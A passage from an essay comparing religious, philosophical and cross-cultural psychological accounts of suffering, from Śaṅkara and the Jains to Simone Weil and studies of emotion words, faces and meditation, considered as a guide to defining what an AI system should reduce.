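Śaṅkara, who probably lived in the eighth century, also blamed suffering on a mistake about the self. He is the best-known philosopher of Advaita ("non-dual") Vedānta, the school that recognises only one self, identical with brahman, the ultimate reality. Sāṃkhya philosophers, by contrast, held that Nature is real and did not promise union (Chapple, 2024).

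In the introduction to his commentary on the *Brahma Sūtra*, Śaṅkara describes how people attribute to the self what belongs to the body, or even to someone else, as when parents feel injured because their child is. Advaitins compare such errors to mistaking a rope for a snake in the dark. The fear ends when someone brings a lamp, without anyone having to drive a snake away. After a person recognizes the error, the body lives on until the effects of the past deeds that produced it run out, as a potter's wheel keeps spinning after the potter lets go. The body can still hurt, but the person no longer takes the pain to be their own.

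For Sāṃkhya philosophers and Advaitins, suffering can make people start looking for a way out, but neither group values it for itself. In Ishvarakrishna and Iyer, the desire to know comes "from the shock of triple misery". Similarly, in the discourse that Anālayo cites, dukkha leads to faith.

Jains give pain a larger role in liberation. They hold that karma is a fine kind of matter that sticks to souls because of passions such as anger and greed, and binds those souls to rebirth. Monks and nuns keep out new karma by restraint and shed the old by austerities such as fasting. In the *Tattvārtha Sūtra*, a summary of doctrine that all the main Jain sects accept, Umāsvāti lists 22 hardships for monks and nuns to bear, including hunger, heat, insect bites and illness.

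Umāsvāti also teaches that causing pain, to oneself or to others, attracts the kind of karma that brings painful feelings. The commentator Pūjyapāda argues that this does not rule out fasting. In his example, a doctor who lances a monk's boil causes pain but acts from compassion, so he acquires no bad karma. Pūjyapāda says the same is true of a monk who fasts without anger.

On this view the same hunger can bind one soul and free another, depending on the state of mind in which each bears it, so a machine that measured only hunger would miss the difference. Jains find value in chosen pain, but this doesn't give anyone permission to inflict it, since Jains are stricter than almost anyone about not harming other creatures, including insects.

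### The Stoics and Epicurus

Greek philosophers also promised a way out of suffering, though they trained their followers more with arguments and memorised maxims than with silent meditation. The Stoics defined distress as a fresh opinion that something bad is present and that it is right to shrink in response. They added "fresh" because grief usually fades even though the loss remains. They also held that only vice is truly bad, so pain, poverty and death cannot make a life go badly, although a sensible person avoids them where possible. On this view, distress over them rests on a false judgment, and correcting that judgment ends it.

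Cicero tells a story about the Stoic Posidonius, who gave a lecture while ill with severe joint disease. Whenever the pain stabbed him, he told it that however troublesome it was, he would never admit it was an evil. Posidonius comes close to the adept, since by Stoic standards he was in pain but not in distress. Cicero also mentions Dionysius of Heraclea, another pupil of the school, whose kidney pain was so bad that he cried out that everything he had believed about pain was false.

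Chrysippus, who built the Stoics' doctrines into a system, thought that the main task in consoling people was to remove their belief that mourning is a duty. He would have seen the loyalty of the widow who would not give up her grief as what kept that grief going.

The Stoics had more trouble with distress over something that really is bad. Cicero describes how Alcibiades wept when Socrates convinced him of his own worthlessness. If vice is an evil, Alcibiades was right that his condition was bad. A Stoic could reply that he was still wrong to think distress was the right response, since he could have set about improving instead. But the judgment that he ought to be distressed is much less obviously false, and many religious teachers have thought that people should weep over their faults.

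Epicurus, whose school competed with the Stoics, considered pain a real evil. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he argues that people need pleasure only when its absence hurts, and that they do everything to be free from pain and fear. He did not mean that they should drink and revel. In the translation on EpicureanFriends, he writes that bread and water "produce the highest pleasure" for someone who needs them.

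Epicurus taught that once all pain is gone, luxuries can vary pleasure but not increase it. His scale therefore ends at a point ordinary people can reach, whereas the temperature model of valence ends at nirvana. If Epicurus was right, designers could leave pleasure out of an AI's value target, as they could if pleasure were only relief.

The Cyrenaics, like Epicurus, made pleasure the goal of life. But according to an ancient report in *Epicurus’ Letter to Menoeceus*, they recognised only pleasures of motion, such as joy, and denied that a state of rest is a pleasure. They compared the painless state to being asleep. This seems a fair objection, because few people would give up every joy for a guarantee of feeling nothing bad.

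Epicurus saw value in pain only when it led to greater pleasure later. According to EBSCO's *Principal Doctrines and Letter to Menoeceus by Epicurus*, his advice on illness was that acute pain rarely lasts long and that chronic illness allows more pleasure than pain. Many people with chronic illnesses would disagree. When Epicurus was dying in great pain, he wrote to a friend that he set his joy at remembering their conversations against the pain. He accepted that the pain was bad and tried to outweigh it, whereas Posidonius refused to call pain bad.

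### John of the Cross and the dark night

John of the Cross, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar, thought that some of the worst suffering a person can have is a gift from God. In *Dark Night of the Soul*, he explains his poem about the soul's journey to union with God. The journey passes through two "nights", which purify first the senses and then the spirit.

In what John of the Cross calls the night of the senses, people who used to delight in spending whole nights in prayer now feel only dryness. John says they suffer less from the dryness than from the fear that they have gone astray. This fear is close to the Buddha's second dart, the mental distress people add to an initial pain, and John tries to remove it. He tells people not to be troubled, to stop forcing themselves to meditate, and to rest in a quiet, loving attention. He even advises them to give up the desire to taste or feel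 God, because it disturbs their peace.

The night of the spirit is far worse, and John of the Cross offers no remedy for it. God's light floods the soul and hurts it for the same reason that bright light hurts diseased eyes, though nothing in the light is painful in itself. John compares the soul to a damp log on a fire, which drives out the water, then blackens the wood and makes it smell, and finally turns it into flame. When the imperfections have burned away, the suffering ends and joy remains.

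The soul suffers most from the conviction that God has rejected it. John thinks this conviction is false, since God is touching the soul only to do it good. Yet he reports that when spiritual directors explain the benefits of the night, sufferers conclude that the directors do not understand, and grieve more. A Stoic would expect the distress to end when someone corrected the mistake. For John, nothing helps until God has finished the purification, which takes some years if it is to be thorough, although there are intervals of relief.

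John feels sorry for these people but also considers them fortunate. He knows that not everyone who feels this way is in a dark night, so he gives three signs that distinguish the night of the senses from melancholia, roughly what people now call depression. The person finds no satisfaction in anything, whether it comes from God or from the world, worries painfully about not serving God, and persistently cannot meditate, however hard they try. He allows that melancholia may also be present without spoiling the purification. A pain rating would not distinguish the two conditions, because it would not record what the person is worried about, which the second sign depends on. Many modern meditators have borrowed the phrase "dark night" for distress that has nothing to do with God.

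John of the Cross writes that the longing for God grows as the fire of love grows. He describes people who feel as though their bones are drying up, and calls their longing "a thirst that kills". Like Buddhists, he holds that attachment, even to holy pleasures, stands in the way of freedom, and he says that a single attachment is enough to prevent it. But he regards the longing for God as love rather than attachment, and believes the suffering prepares the soul for more love.

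### Simone Weil on affliction

The French philosopher Simone Weil, who died in 1943, borrowed heavily from John but came to a bleaker conclusion. She distinguished ordinary suffering from *malheur*, usually translated as "affliction". Eugenio (2025), in *Simone Weil on Living in an Afflicted World*, quotes her requirement that affliction attack a life physically, psychologically and socially. For Weil, there is no real affliction without social degradation, or at least the fear of it. A respected athlete with a broken leg suffers but is not afflicted, while a sick man who has lost his job, his friends and his sense of worth probably is.

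Affliction is hard to detect. In *The Love of God and Affliction*, Weil writes that its victims have no words for what has happened to them, and that other people, even those who have suffered a great deal, have no idea what it is. In another passage, quoted in Church Life Journal's *Can Christianity Stop at Good Friday?*, she says that people may notice only that the afflicted behave strangely, and blame them for it. If she is right, neither victims' reports nor other people's judgments are reliable ways to detect the worst suffering.

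According to Church Life Journal, Weil's affliction differs from John's night of the spirit in two ways. Affliction can strike anyone, whereas the night comes only to a few people who have prepared for it. The night also leads to union with God, while nobody ever moves permanently beyond the reach of affliction.

In *Gravity and Grace*, Weil says Christianity is great because it seeks "a supernatural use" for suffering rather than a remedy. She also insists that people should do all they can to avoid affliction, and she denies that anything could make up for a single tear from a child. She thinks people should accept suffering because it exists, not to make it less bitter. She would therefore be suspicious of anyone who recommended the adept's attitude to make a kidney stone easier to bear. In a notebook passage on bodily pain that The Marginalian (2015) reproduces, she says that using the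 sufferings that chance brings is better than imposing discipline on oneself, which puts her at odds with the Jains.

Weil's statements about suffering are difficult to combine. She tells people to avoid affliction, to find a use for suffering, and not to love it for its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* explains that she treated some contradictions as "mystery", in which irreconcilable things appear together in a unity beyond understanding, such as the existence of affliction alongside an all-powerful and wholly good God. A reader can accept such a mystery, but a reward function has to give each outcome a single number. Eugenio argues that Weil did not make a fetish of suffering and that her philosophy calls for relieving it, in others as well as oneself. *Gravity and Grace* does not rule this out, but it emphasizes acceptance far more than relief.

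### Sufi longing

Sufis, the mystics of Islam, often describe suffering as separation from God. Patheos' *Suffering and the Problem of Evil* compares it to a lover's separation from the beloved and quotes the Persian poet Rumi, who wanted a heart split by this pain so that he could explain his longing. The medieval scholar Ibn al-Qayyim collected Arabic names for love, and according to Traversing Tradition's *On Love, Duty, and Suffering* (2025), many of them revolve around yearning, suffering and burning.

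Rumi, in *How God Answers Prayers*, tells of a man who calls on God, hears no reply and fears that God has turned him away. Khidr, a mysterious guide in Islamic tradition, brings him God's explanation that the man's calling is God's "Here I am", and that his need, pain and burning are God's message to him. John's penitents have the same fear, and John also explains that what feels like rejection is God's presence. Although the two accounts come from different religions, they may not be independent. Some scholars think that Sufi writings influenced the Spanish mystics, though others doubt it.

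Sufis do expect the longing to end, but only in reunion. A saying collected by Islam and Sufism describes it as a fire that nothing else can put out. In a poem on Metalevel's *Why the answer to prayer is delayed*, angels ask God to help a man who is weeping in prayer. God answers that the delay is for the man's benefit. Need has dragged him to God "by the hair", and if God removed it at once, the man would return to his idle amusements and come to ruin. An AI system that relieved his distress as quickly as possible would do what God refuses to do in the poem.

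Some Sufis also seek hardship in forty-day retreats of hunger, thirst and prayer. The Fountain's *Chela 2 (Suffering)* says that a practised dervish never wants the suffering to end. After forty days, a guide examines the dervish's heart and dreams and either ends the retreat or assigns more. The dervish cannot reliably judge how much is enough, and the guide has no fixed amount in mind.

### The three cases

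None of these authors assessed exactly the adept, the contented person and the mystic, so several entries in the table extend what they wrote about similar people. Each entry gives a verdict on whether the person suffers, then describes what a follower of the tradition would do about it.

| Tradition | Adept in pain without aversion | Contented person | Mystic who refuses relief |
|---|---|---|---|
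| Buddhism | Dukkha as painful feeling and as conditioned existence, but no second dart or craving. Treat the illness. | No painful feeling, but dukkha through change and conditioned existence. Train away any craving. | Dukkha as painful feeling and usually as craving. Ease the craving. |
| Sāṃkhya and Yoga | Body and mind suffer, and the Self only seems to. Prevent future pain. | Suffers, in the eyes of the discerning. Teach discernment. | Suffers mentally. Teach discernment. |
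| Advaita Vedānta | The body hurts, but a person with insight does not take the pain as their own. Let the body run its course. | Not in pain, but under an illusion that leads to it. Teach the truth about the self. | Suffers from a separation that is not real. Teach the truth about the self. |
| Jainism | In pain, which can shed karma. Bear it calmly. | Not in pain, but gathering karma. Restrain the pleasures. | Suffers from an attachment. Give it up. |
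| Stoics | In pain but not in distress. Avoid the pain if virtue allows. | Not in distress, but wrong about what is good. Correct the judgment. | In distress. Correct the judgment. |
| Epicurus | Suffers. Reduce the pain or outweigh it. | Does not suffer. Change nothing unless the pleasures lead to pain. | Suffers from an empty desire. Remove it. |
| John of the Cross | In pain. *Dark Night* has no rule for kidney stones. | Does not suffer, but is attached. God may take the false peace away. | Suffers. Wait for union with God. |
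| Weil | Suffers, but is not afflicted. Relieve the pain if possible. | May be in hell without knowing it. Do not protect the illusion. | Suffers. Pay attention, without offering consolation. |
| Sufis | Suffers. In a retreat, the guide decides when it ends. | Separated from God without feeling it. Awaken the longing. | Suffers. Wait for reunion with God. |

Agreement about who is suffering does not settle whose suffering to reduce. The mystic is the one person whom everyone agrees is suffering, so a designer who relied only on that agreement would consider the mystic the clearest case for help. The designer would then take away something that John, Weil and the Sufis think the mystic should keep.

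Buddhists might also hesitate over the mystic's longing. In the *Cūḷavedalla Sutta*, the nun Dhammadinnā describes people who grieve because they long for liberation. She says this grief has no underlying tendency to aversion and helps them give aversion up. Elsewhere the Buddha teaches people to use such grief and later leave it behind, so a Buddhist teacher might let such longing continue for a while. Jains are less patient with longing. They tell of Indrabhūti Gautama, the chief disciple of their teacher Mahāvīra, whose love for Mahāvīra kept him from full knowledge until after Mahāvīra died.

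The contented person is the opposite case. Almost everyone would want to change this person, and only Epicurus would be happy not to. Yet only the Buddhists and the followers of Sāṃkhya and Yoga say the person is suffering. The others object to ignorance, bad karma, false judgment or distance from God. Weil goes furthest. Her idea of hell is "false beatitude", or wrongly believing oneself to be in paradise, which she contrasts with the usual idea of suffering without consolation. A system that minimised felt suffering would have no reason to disturb someone in that state, and might put more people in it.

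A designer could try to avoid these conflicts by following each person's own wishes, so that the mystic keeps the longing and the contented person keeps the pleasures. That is a reasonable policy, but the target would then be respect for people's choices, not something derived from an account of suffering.

### The common core and its critics

The table compares doctrines, but defenders of a common core of mystical experience would say that doctrines are the wrong thing to compare. The philosopher Walter Stace made the classic case for this view in *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960). He separated experience from interpretation, using the example of a museum visitor who tries to shake hands with a wax policeman. The visitor sees the same figure as someone who knows it is wax, but interprets it differently. Stace argued that mystics across religions report a state in which sensations, images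 and thoughts disappear, leaving only a unified awareness and a feeling of blessedness and peace. A Christian calls it union with God and an Advaitin calls it knowledge of brahman, but on Stace's view they may well have had the same experience and interpreted it differently.

Later defenders strengthened the argument. Robert Forman, who edited *The Problem of Pure Consciousness* (1990), argued that if a person is awake but aware of nothing in particular, culture has no content to shape. The psychologist Ralph Hood turned Stace's description into a questionnaire. When he and his colleagues gave it to people in the United States and Iran, the answers grouped in much the same way in both countries. Defenders can also point to mystics whose own authorities condemned them, such as the Sufi al-Ḥallāj, remembered for saying "I am the Truth". These mystics were evidently not just repeating what their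 teachers had told them to expect.

Steven Katz replied in his 1978 essay *Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism* that no experience is pure or unmediated. He argued that years of teaching and practice shape both what mystics experience and how they later describe it. Jewish mystics, for example, usually report clinging closely to God while remaining distinct, as their tradition leads them to expect, rather than dissolving into God. Katz also argued that shared vocabulary is not evidence that experiences are alike. When two mystics both call their experiences ineffable, they are saying only that neither can describe what happened.

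That last argument seems right, and it applies to agreement in words. Sufis, Christians and Buddhists can all talk of burning, surrender and peace without meaning the same thing, just as Patañjali and the Buddhists used *saṃskāra* for different things. Katz's larger thesis is harder to establish, because he supports it with examples of difference, which cannot show that a state without content never occurs. If such states do occur, Forman's argument would defeat the thesis, but it is a separate question whether old texts are reliable evidence of them.

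Even if Stace is entirely right, he shows at most that people across traditions find peace when their ordinary sense of self falls away. That is less useful to an AI designer than it seems, because it does not show that the traditions make the same value judgments. A state without thoughts includes no judgment about the pain of a kidney stone or whether the mystic should take the pill. Stace himself classes such judgments as interpretation, where he expects the traditions to differ.

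A common core that leaves mystical states aside might be more useful. Most of these authors hold that people contribute to their own suffering through craving, a mistake about the self, passion, false judgment, empty desire or attachment. Weil fits least well, because she holds that affliction can crush people from outside. The pattern is real, though the authors were not all independent. Weil read John and the Upanishads, and Christian writers learned from the Stoics. The pattern would justify checking whether changing people's reactions reduces their distress, but it doesn't settle which reactions to change. John and the Jains would give opposite answers about whether to change the mystic's love.

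If Katz is right, that disagreement may not be about the same experience. A Sufi who has learned to hear God in longing and a Jain who has learned to see attachment in it might feel different things when they long for someone. Each tradition's assessment of longing could then be correct for the people it has trained, and an AI system would have to know how someone had learned to suffer before judging whether to help.

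## Whether languages and cultures share a concept of suffering

Monks and mystics have unusual training, so their disagreements about suffering might matter less if everyone else already meant the same thing by the word. Developers rely on a similar assumption whenever they ask people in different countries to rate how bad they feel or to pick the kinder of two answers. Linguists have tested the assumption by comparing emotion words across languages, and psychologists by showing people faces and asking them how they would like to feel.

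### Words that name more than one emotion

Words that a dictionary pairs, such as the English "love" and the Turkish *sevgi*, may not mean the same thing. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) instead examines colexification, which occurs when speakers use one word for two concepts. Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while speakers of a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. People often colexify concepts that seem alike to them. Grief may therefore seem closer to regret for Persian speakers and closer to anxiety for Dargwa speakers.

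The researchers collected such cases from 2,474 languages, covering 24 emotion concepts. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network linking concepts that shared a word and used an algorithm to sort the concepts into clusters. They then scored how well the clusters of each pair of families matched, with 0 meaning no better than chance and scores near 1 meaning close agreement. The average score was 0.09 across all pairs and 0.22 across only those that matched better than chance would predict. For colour words, the same averages were 0.35 and 0.41.

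Anxiety, for example, was close in meaning to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Emotion words had slightly more similar meanings in families whose speakers live near each other (the correlation was about 0.26), which suggests that people partly inherit or borrow these meanings.

The clusters still had something in common across language families. The researchers had 200 online participants rate the emotion concepts on six qualities, including valence, activation (how stirred up the body is) and dominance. They used these ratings to predict which cluster each concept belonged to, then left out one quality at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Leaving out valence worsened the predictions most in 13 of the 19 families they could test, and leaving out activation did so in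 the other six. The remaining four qualities mattered far less. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster, although speakers of some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere separate good feelings from bad ones. It is weaker evidence about the feelings themselves, since people can use one word for things they easily tell apart, as English speakers do when they call both ovens and chillies "hot". The valence ratings also came from one group of 200 people, so the model could not detect that speakers of another language might find the same emotion more pleasant.

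Other research on emotion words supports the result for valence. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, found that the four best-connected concepts were GOOD, WANT, BAD and LOVE. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* summarises a separate series of studies in which valence, power, arousal and novelty appeared in every language examined. But valence alone doesn't single out suffering. Boredom, irritation and grief all feel bad, but few people would call irritation suffering.

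### "Pain" and "suffering" as English words

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has long argued that researchers who write in English mistake the concepts behind English words for human universals. In *Is pain a human universal?* (2012), she says that discussions of pain tend to be as ethnocentric and obscure as discussions of emotion in general. In *"Pain" and "suffering" in cross-linguistic perspective* (2014), she criticises anthropologists and philosophers for using "suffering" as if every culture had the concept. She argues that the concept in European languages has Christian origins, and contrasts it with the Buddhist concept of dukkha. If she is right, a designer who sets out to reduce "suffering" is already using a partly Christian concept before consulting any Buddhist text.

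Wierzbicka and her colleagues compare words by breaking them down into simpler ones. Goddard and Ye (2014), in *Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures*, list 65 basic meanings that they believe have equivalents in all or most languages, including FEEL, GOOD, BAD, WANT and DON'T WANT. Linguists have drawn up matching lists for about 30 languages. Defining words with these basic meanings lets them compare definitions across languages without treating English as the standard.

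Their definition of the English word "pain" begins with someone who feels something bad. The feeling is like what a person can feel when something bad is happening to a part of their body, that part feels bad because of it, and the person cannot help thinking "I don't want this".

The last clause makes aversion part of the meaning of "pain", so the adept with a kidney stone is an odd case for English speakers. They could still say the adept is in pain, because the definition requires only a feeling *like* the one in the typical scene. But if the definition is right, that scene includes both a painful feeling and the wish for it to stop, which Buddhists try to separate. An English speaker who rates their "pain" may be rating a mixture of both.

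The method has weaknesses. Goddard and Ye acknowledge that linguists have no mechanical procedure for finding a definition and have revised many. The list of basic meanings has changed too. DON'T WANT was one of the 13 that Wierzbicka proposed in 1972, but it was then off the list for 15 years until linguists restored it. Since aversion is so important in Buddhist accounts, it would be useful to know how secure DON'T WANT's place on the list is.

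Other linguists treat pain as universal. In *Conceptualization of Pain* (2009), which predates Wierzbicka's two articles, Bonch-Osmolovskaya, Rakhilina and Reznikova compared the verbs for unpleasant bodily sensations in 23 languages and called pain one of the most universal areas of human experience. They also found the verbs hard to compare, because speakers' use of them depends on such varied factors, and proposed a database to help.

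These views conflict less than they seem to, because people can share an experience without dividing it up the same way. Goddard and Ye accept that speakers who lack a word for a feeling may still have the feeling, but they deny that the English word "pain" marks a natural boundary. Even the French *douleur* differs enough in meaning that people use the two words differently, and Japanese has a special class of words for fine differences in how pain feels.

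The case for a universal concept is stronger for pain than for suffering. A linguist can point to a burn and ask people what they call the feeling, but has no comparable example for suffering, which in English covers burns, bereavement and years of loneliness. Someone who groups these together is already relying on a theory about what they have in common.

### What people see in faces

The differences between people's words for suffering might not matter much if people everywhere recognised it in a face. The psychologist Paul Ekman provided famous evidence of this kind of recognition. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how members of a community in Papua New Guinea who had no writing showed how they would look in various situations, such as the death of their child. Americans identified the emotions with high accuracy. Many psychologists concluded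 that anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness each have a universal facial signal.

In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), Gendron, Hoemann, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues tested this conclusion in northern Tanzania. They showed six posed photographs to 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans and asked what each person in the photographs was feeling. The Americans named the expected emotion 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%.

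The pouting face, which is supposed to signal sadness, matters most for a study of suffering. About three-quarters of the Americans called it sad. Among the Hadza, only 12% did, while 26% used a word for anger and 42% said the person was crying. Across all the faces, the Hadza described actions far more often than the Americans did. Someone who answers "crying" may understand that the person is unhappy, but a developer who collected only emotion words would miss that answer.

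In a second experiment, the researchers told participants a short story about an emotional event and asked them to choose the matching face from two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the faces differed in valence but not in arousal, the Hadza chose the expected one about 77% of the time. When the faces were alike in both, they chose it 64% of the time. The Americans scored 87% in both conditions. Gendron and colleagues conclude that people in different societies perceive valence in similar ways but learn to see specific emotions.

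That conclusion seems right about valence but a little strong about emotions, since the Hadza did better than chance even on the hardest choices. Their clearest success was with fear, at 72%, though the rate was lower among those with little schooling and little Swahili. The photographs were also posed by people in a Western country. Earlier research is divided. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments in small-scale societies from 2008 onwards, four of which supported universal recognition.

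Other psychologists object that small studies with a few stock expressions can detect only crude differences, such as pleasant versus unpleasant. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants used a webcam to record themselves imitating faces from a set of 4,659 photographs, and rated what each expression meant using 48 terms in English, Chinese, Spanish or Amharic. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each country's ratings from the imitations, without any information about which words were translations of each other.

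The study found 28 kinds of expression, 21 of which showed strong evidence of being universal. People in all six countries matched 12 of them, including "pain" and "sadness", with the most direct translation. "Distress", which is perhaps closer to suffering, showed a similar pattern but fell short of statistical significance in Ethiopia, where the sample was only 149 people.

Brooks and colleagues make a good case that people share more than a distinction between good and bad. But everyone in their study had a computer and a webcam, and participants in half of the countries used the English terms, so shared media and schooling could explain some of the agreement. The lead authors also work for a company, Hume AI. A grimace of pain may well be recognisable in most places, but that helps little with the people Simone Weil worried about, whose affliction others notice only as strange behaviour.

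### What people want to feel

People who agree that a feeling is bad can still disagree about whether to get rid of it. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai therefore distinguishes "actual affect", how people feel, from "ideal affect", how they would like to feel. Tsai, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues (2013), in *The Religious Shaping of Feeling*, argue that culture influences ideal affect more than actual affect. For example, an American and a Hong Kong Chinese student might feel equally calm, but only one of them might like feeling that way.

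In *Good feelings in Christianity and Buddhism* (2007), Tsai and two colleagues tested the idea on religious texts. They used a computer program to find words for excited and calm states in translations of the Gospels and of popular Buddhist sutras. Trained coders then judged whether each passage encouraged readers to feel that way. The words were about equally common in both, but the Gospels encouraged excitement more than the sutras did. Among best-selling self-help books, the Christian ones encouraged excitement more and calm less than the Buddhist ones did.

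The emotional tone of believers' language may not match that of their sacred texts. *Christians and Buddhists Are Comparably Happy on Twitter* found that Christians used slightly more positive emotion words and Buddhists slightly more negative ones, but these differences did not mirror the two religions' sacred texts.

Excitement and calm are both pleasant, so the textual comparison shows a disagreement about which pleasant feelings to want but reveals little about unpleasant ones. *Buddhist-inspired meditation increases the value of calm* (2013) calls the differences between Buddhists and Christians over unpleasant states "less clear". Tsai and colleagues mention a survey in which Muslims rated sadness and shame as more desirable than Christians and Buddhists did. That would fit the Sufi teachers who valued longing, though the survey was not about Sufis.

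People can also come to want a feeling more without feeling it more. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to eight weeks of meditation classes, eight weeks of improvisational theatre, or no class. The meditators came to want calm more than the others did but did not report feeling any calmer, so the gap between how they felt and how they wanted to feel grew. A system that tracked only their feelings would have detected no change, while one that tracked unsatisfied wants might have rated them as worse off because of the class.

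### How much people want to avoid feeling bad

Birgit Koopmann-Holm and Tsai extended this research to the feelings people want to avoid, beginning with Americans and Germans. In *Focusing on the negative* (2014), they compared over 700 sympathy cards from the two countries. The American cards had fewer negative words and fewer images of dying, as Fradera (2014) explains in *What can bereavement cards tell us about cultural differences*. Students in the two countries reported feeling unpleasant emotions about equally often, but the Americans were keener to avoid them. The paper's four studies involved 525 students, according to Stanford News (2015).

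*The Cultural Shaping of Compassion* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2017) describes a study in which German and European American students imagined that an acquaintance's father had died and chose a card from each of three pairs. One card in each pair dwelt on the loss, with a message such as "take time to grieve", and the other was more hopeful. Among the Germans, 72% chose at least one sadder card, compared with 37% of the European Americans. The more someone wanted to avoid negative feelings, the less comfortable they were with the sadder cards.

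To test whether avoidance causes the preference, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai had some students push a joystick away whenever a negative image appeared, and had others pull it towards themselves. Those who pushed then preferred the hopeful cards more strongly than those who pulled. This is evidence that avoidance contributes to the preference, though the exercise was brief and the death was hypothetical.

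The difference between Germans and Americans is easy to exaggerate. A German who chose two hopeful cards and one sad one would count towards the 72%. In a later study, students chose from two pairs of cards the ones they would rather receive if they were bereaved. Only 38% of the Germans and 16% of the Americans chose a sadder card even once, so most students in both groups chose only hopeful ones. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai also say that people in both countries want to avoid negative states more than they want to avoid positive ones.

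They suggest that settlers who had left Europe to escape hardship created an American culture of overcoming it, while those who stayed behind learned to accept it. Students who endorsed these "frontier" values did want to avoid negative feelings more. But almost any result can be explained by a story about national character. *Can culture and universalism co-exist in affective neuroscience?* describes researchers who used German rationalism to explain why Germans *suppress* most emotions, and acknowledges that such explanations have been mostly theoretical.

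A more recent study, *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025), compared 59 American and 55 Mexican students. Participants rated how often they wanted to avoid each of 37 feelings, and the researchers subtracted each person's overall average from their ratings of the negative feelings. The Americans scored 1.16 and the Mexicans 0.86. Both scores are well above zero, so both groups particularly wanted to avoid feeling bad, though the Americans did so more strongly.

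The students also looked at 300 pairs of faces and picked the more compassionate face in each. For each country, the researchers had blended photographs of many women into a single base face. They made each pair by adding a random pattern of visual noise to one copy of the base face and the reverse pattern to another. Averaging the faces a student picked produced a picture of what compassion looked like to that student. The Mexicans' pictures looked sadder than the Americans'. The Mexicans also mentioned sharing the person's feelings more often when describing the best response to someone bereaved. However, the researchers recruited fewer than the 128 participants they had aimed for. They also used a white base face for the Americans and a Latina one for the Mexicans, which might account for some of the difference in the pictures.

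Hernandez and colleagues report that Americans also want to avoid negative feelings more than Germans, Chinese people and Ecuadorians do. These results are encouraging, but every comparison includes the United States, so the pattern may reflect something about Americans more than about cultures in general. Koopmann-Holm is also an author of both the German and the Mexican studies, so replications by other groups would make the finding more secure.

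Wanting to avoid a feeling is different from using avoidance to cope. The systematic review *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* found that East Asians used avoidance more than Westerners in seven of eleven studies. Avoidance was also associated with worse mental health in both groups across seven studies. This fits the view that aversion causes suffering, but it could equally mean that people in distress have more to avoid.

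### How far the agreement goes

There is strong evidence that people across cultures agree about valence, the difference between good and bad feelings. People whose languages have little in common separate good feelings from bad ones, the Hadza can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one, and students in every country compared mostly want to avoid feeling bad. But people differ in how positive or negative they consider particular emotions. In *Two Sides of Emotion*, Chinese and Korean participants rated sadness as more positive than Americans and Canadians did, and participants saw both positive and negative sides in all six basic emotions.

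Mixed feelings make it hard to give each experience a single number. Hernandez and colleagues cite anthropologists who describe Indigenous South Americans crying while they sing and dance with joy at the burials of young children. A single scale from bad to good might give those mourners about the same middling score as someone who is mildly bored.

People agree much less about suffering as a category. The pained face is the best candidate for something more specific that they share, but it covers only part of what English speakers call suffering. Emotion concepts cluster differently across language families, so a word for one kind of misery may have a counterpart that includes regret in a second language and anxiety in a third. People who agree that someone feels bad also disagree about how a kind person would respond. An American friend of the grieving widow might send a card saying that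 time will heal her soul, while a German friend's card might tell her to take time to grieve, and each might find the other's card a little unfeeling. A reward model trained on both friends' choices would learn either a compromise or the preference of whichever country supplied more labellers.

A designer could avoid the word "suffering" and instead ask people whether they feel something bad and whether they want it to stop. Both questions use meanings that Goddard and Ye consider close to universal, and together they roughly separate a painful feeling from aversion to it. They would probably be easier to translate than "How much are you suffering?" But none of these studies shows that "very bad" is equally bad in Hadzane and in English, so the answers could not simply be added together.

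## What meditation changes in pain and its unpleasantness

If people can say separately whether they feel something bad and whether they want it to stop, researchers can test whether training changes one answer without changing the other. Buddhist teachers claim that it does. In the discourse on the two darts, a trained person still feels pain but adds no distress to it. Bodily pain is convenient for testing this because a laboratory can produce it on demand, at a known strength, in consenting volunteers.

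### The standard experiment

An experimenter holds a probe against a volunteer's leg or forearm and heats it to just under 50°C, which hurts but does not damage the skin. The volunteer then rates the pain's intensity and its unpleasantness separately. Most people don't usually separate the two, so researchers have to teach them how. Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015), in *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo*, told volunteers to think of a radio. The pain's intensity is like the radio's loudness, and its unpleasantness is like the unpleasantness of the sound, which depends only partly on loudness.

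The unpleasantness rating can reflect both darts, because the first dart is itself unpleasant. A volunteer who rates unpleasantness at 3 might be feeling a bare pain, or a weaker pain with some dread. So a fall in unpleasantness supports the Buddhist claim, but it doesn't measure aversion directly. The Mind & Life Institute, which promotes research on contemplative practice and helped to fund that study, instead equates the first dart with intensity and the second with unpleasantness.

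The other difficulty is that people who have just learned to meditate expect it to help, and expecting relief often brings some. Zeidan and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 75 healthy people with no meditation experience to four groups, two of which received convincing fake treatments. One was petroleum jelly that volunteers believed was the anaesthetic lidocaine. The researchers made it seem to work by secretly turning down the heat after applying it, a little further each day. The other was a sham meditation class, with the same teacher and room but none of the instructions that define mindfulness. After four days of training, everyone received the full 49°C heat again in a brain scanner.

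| Group | Training | Change in intensity | Change in unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness (17 people) | Followed the breath and let thoughts pass without judging them | −27% | −44% |
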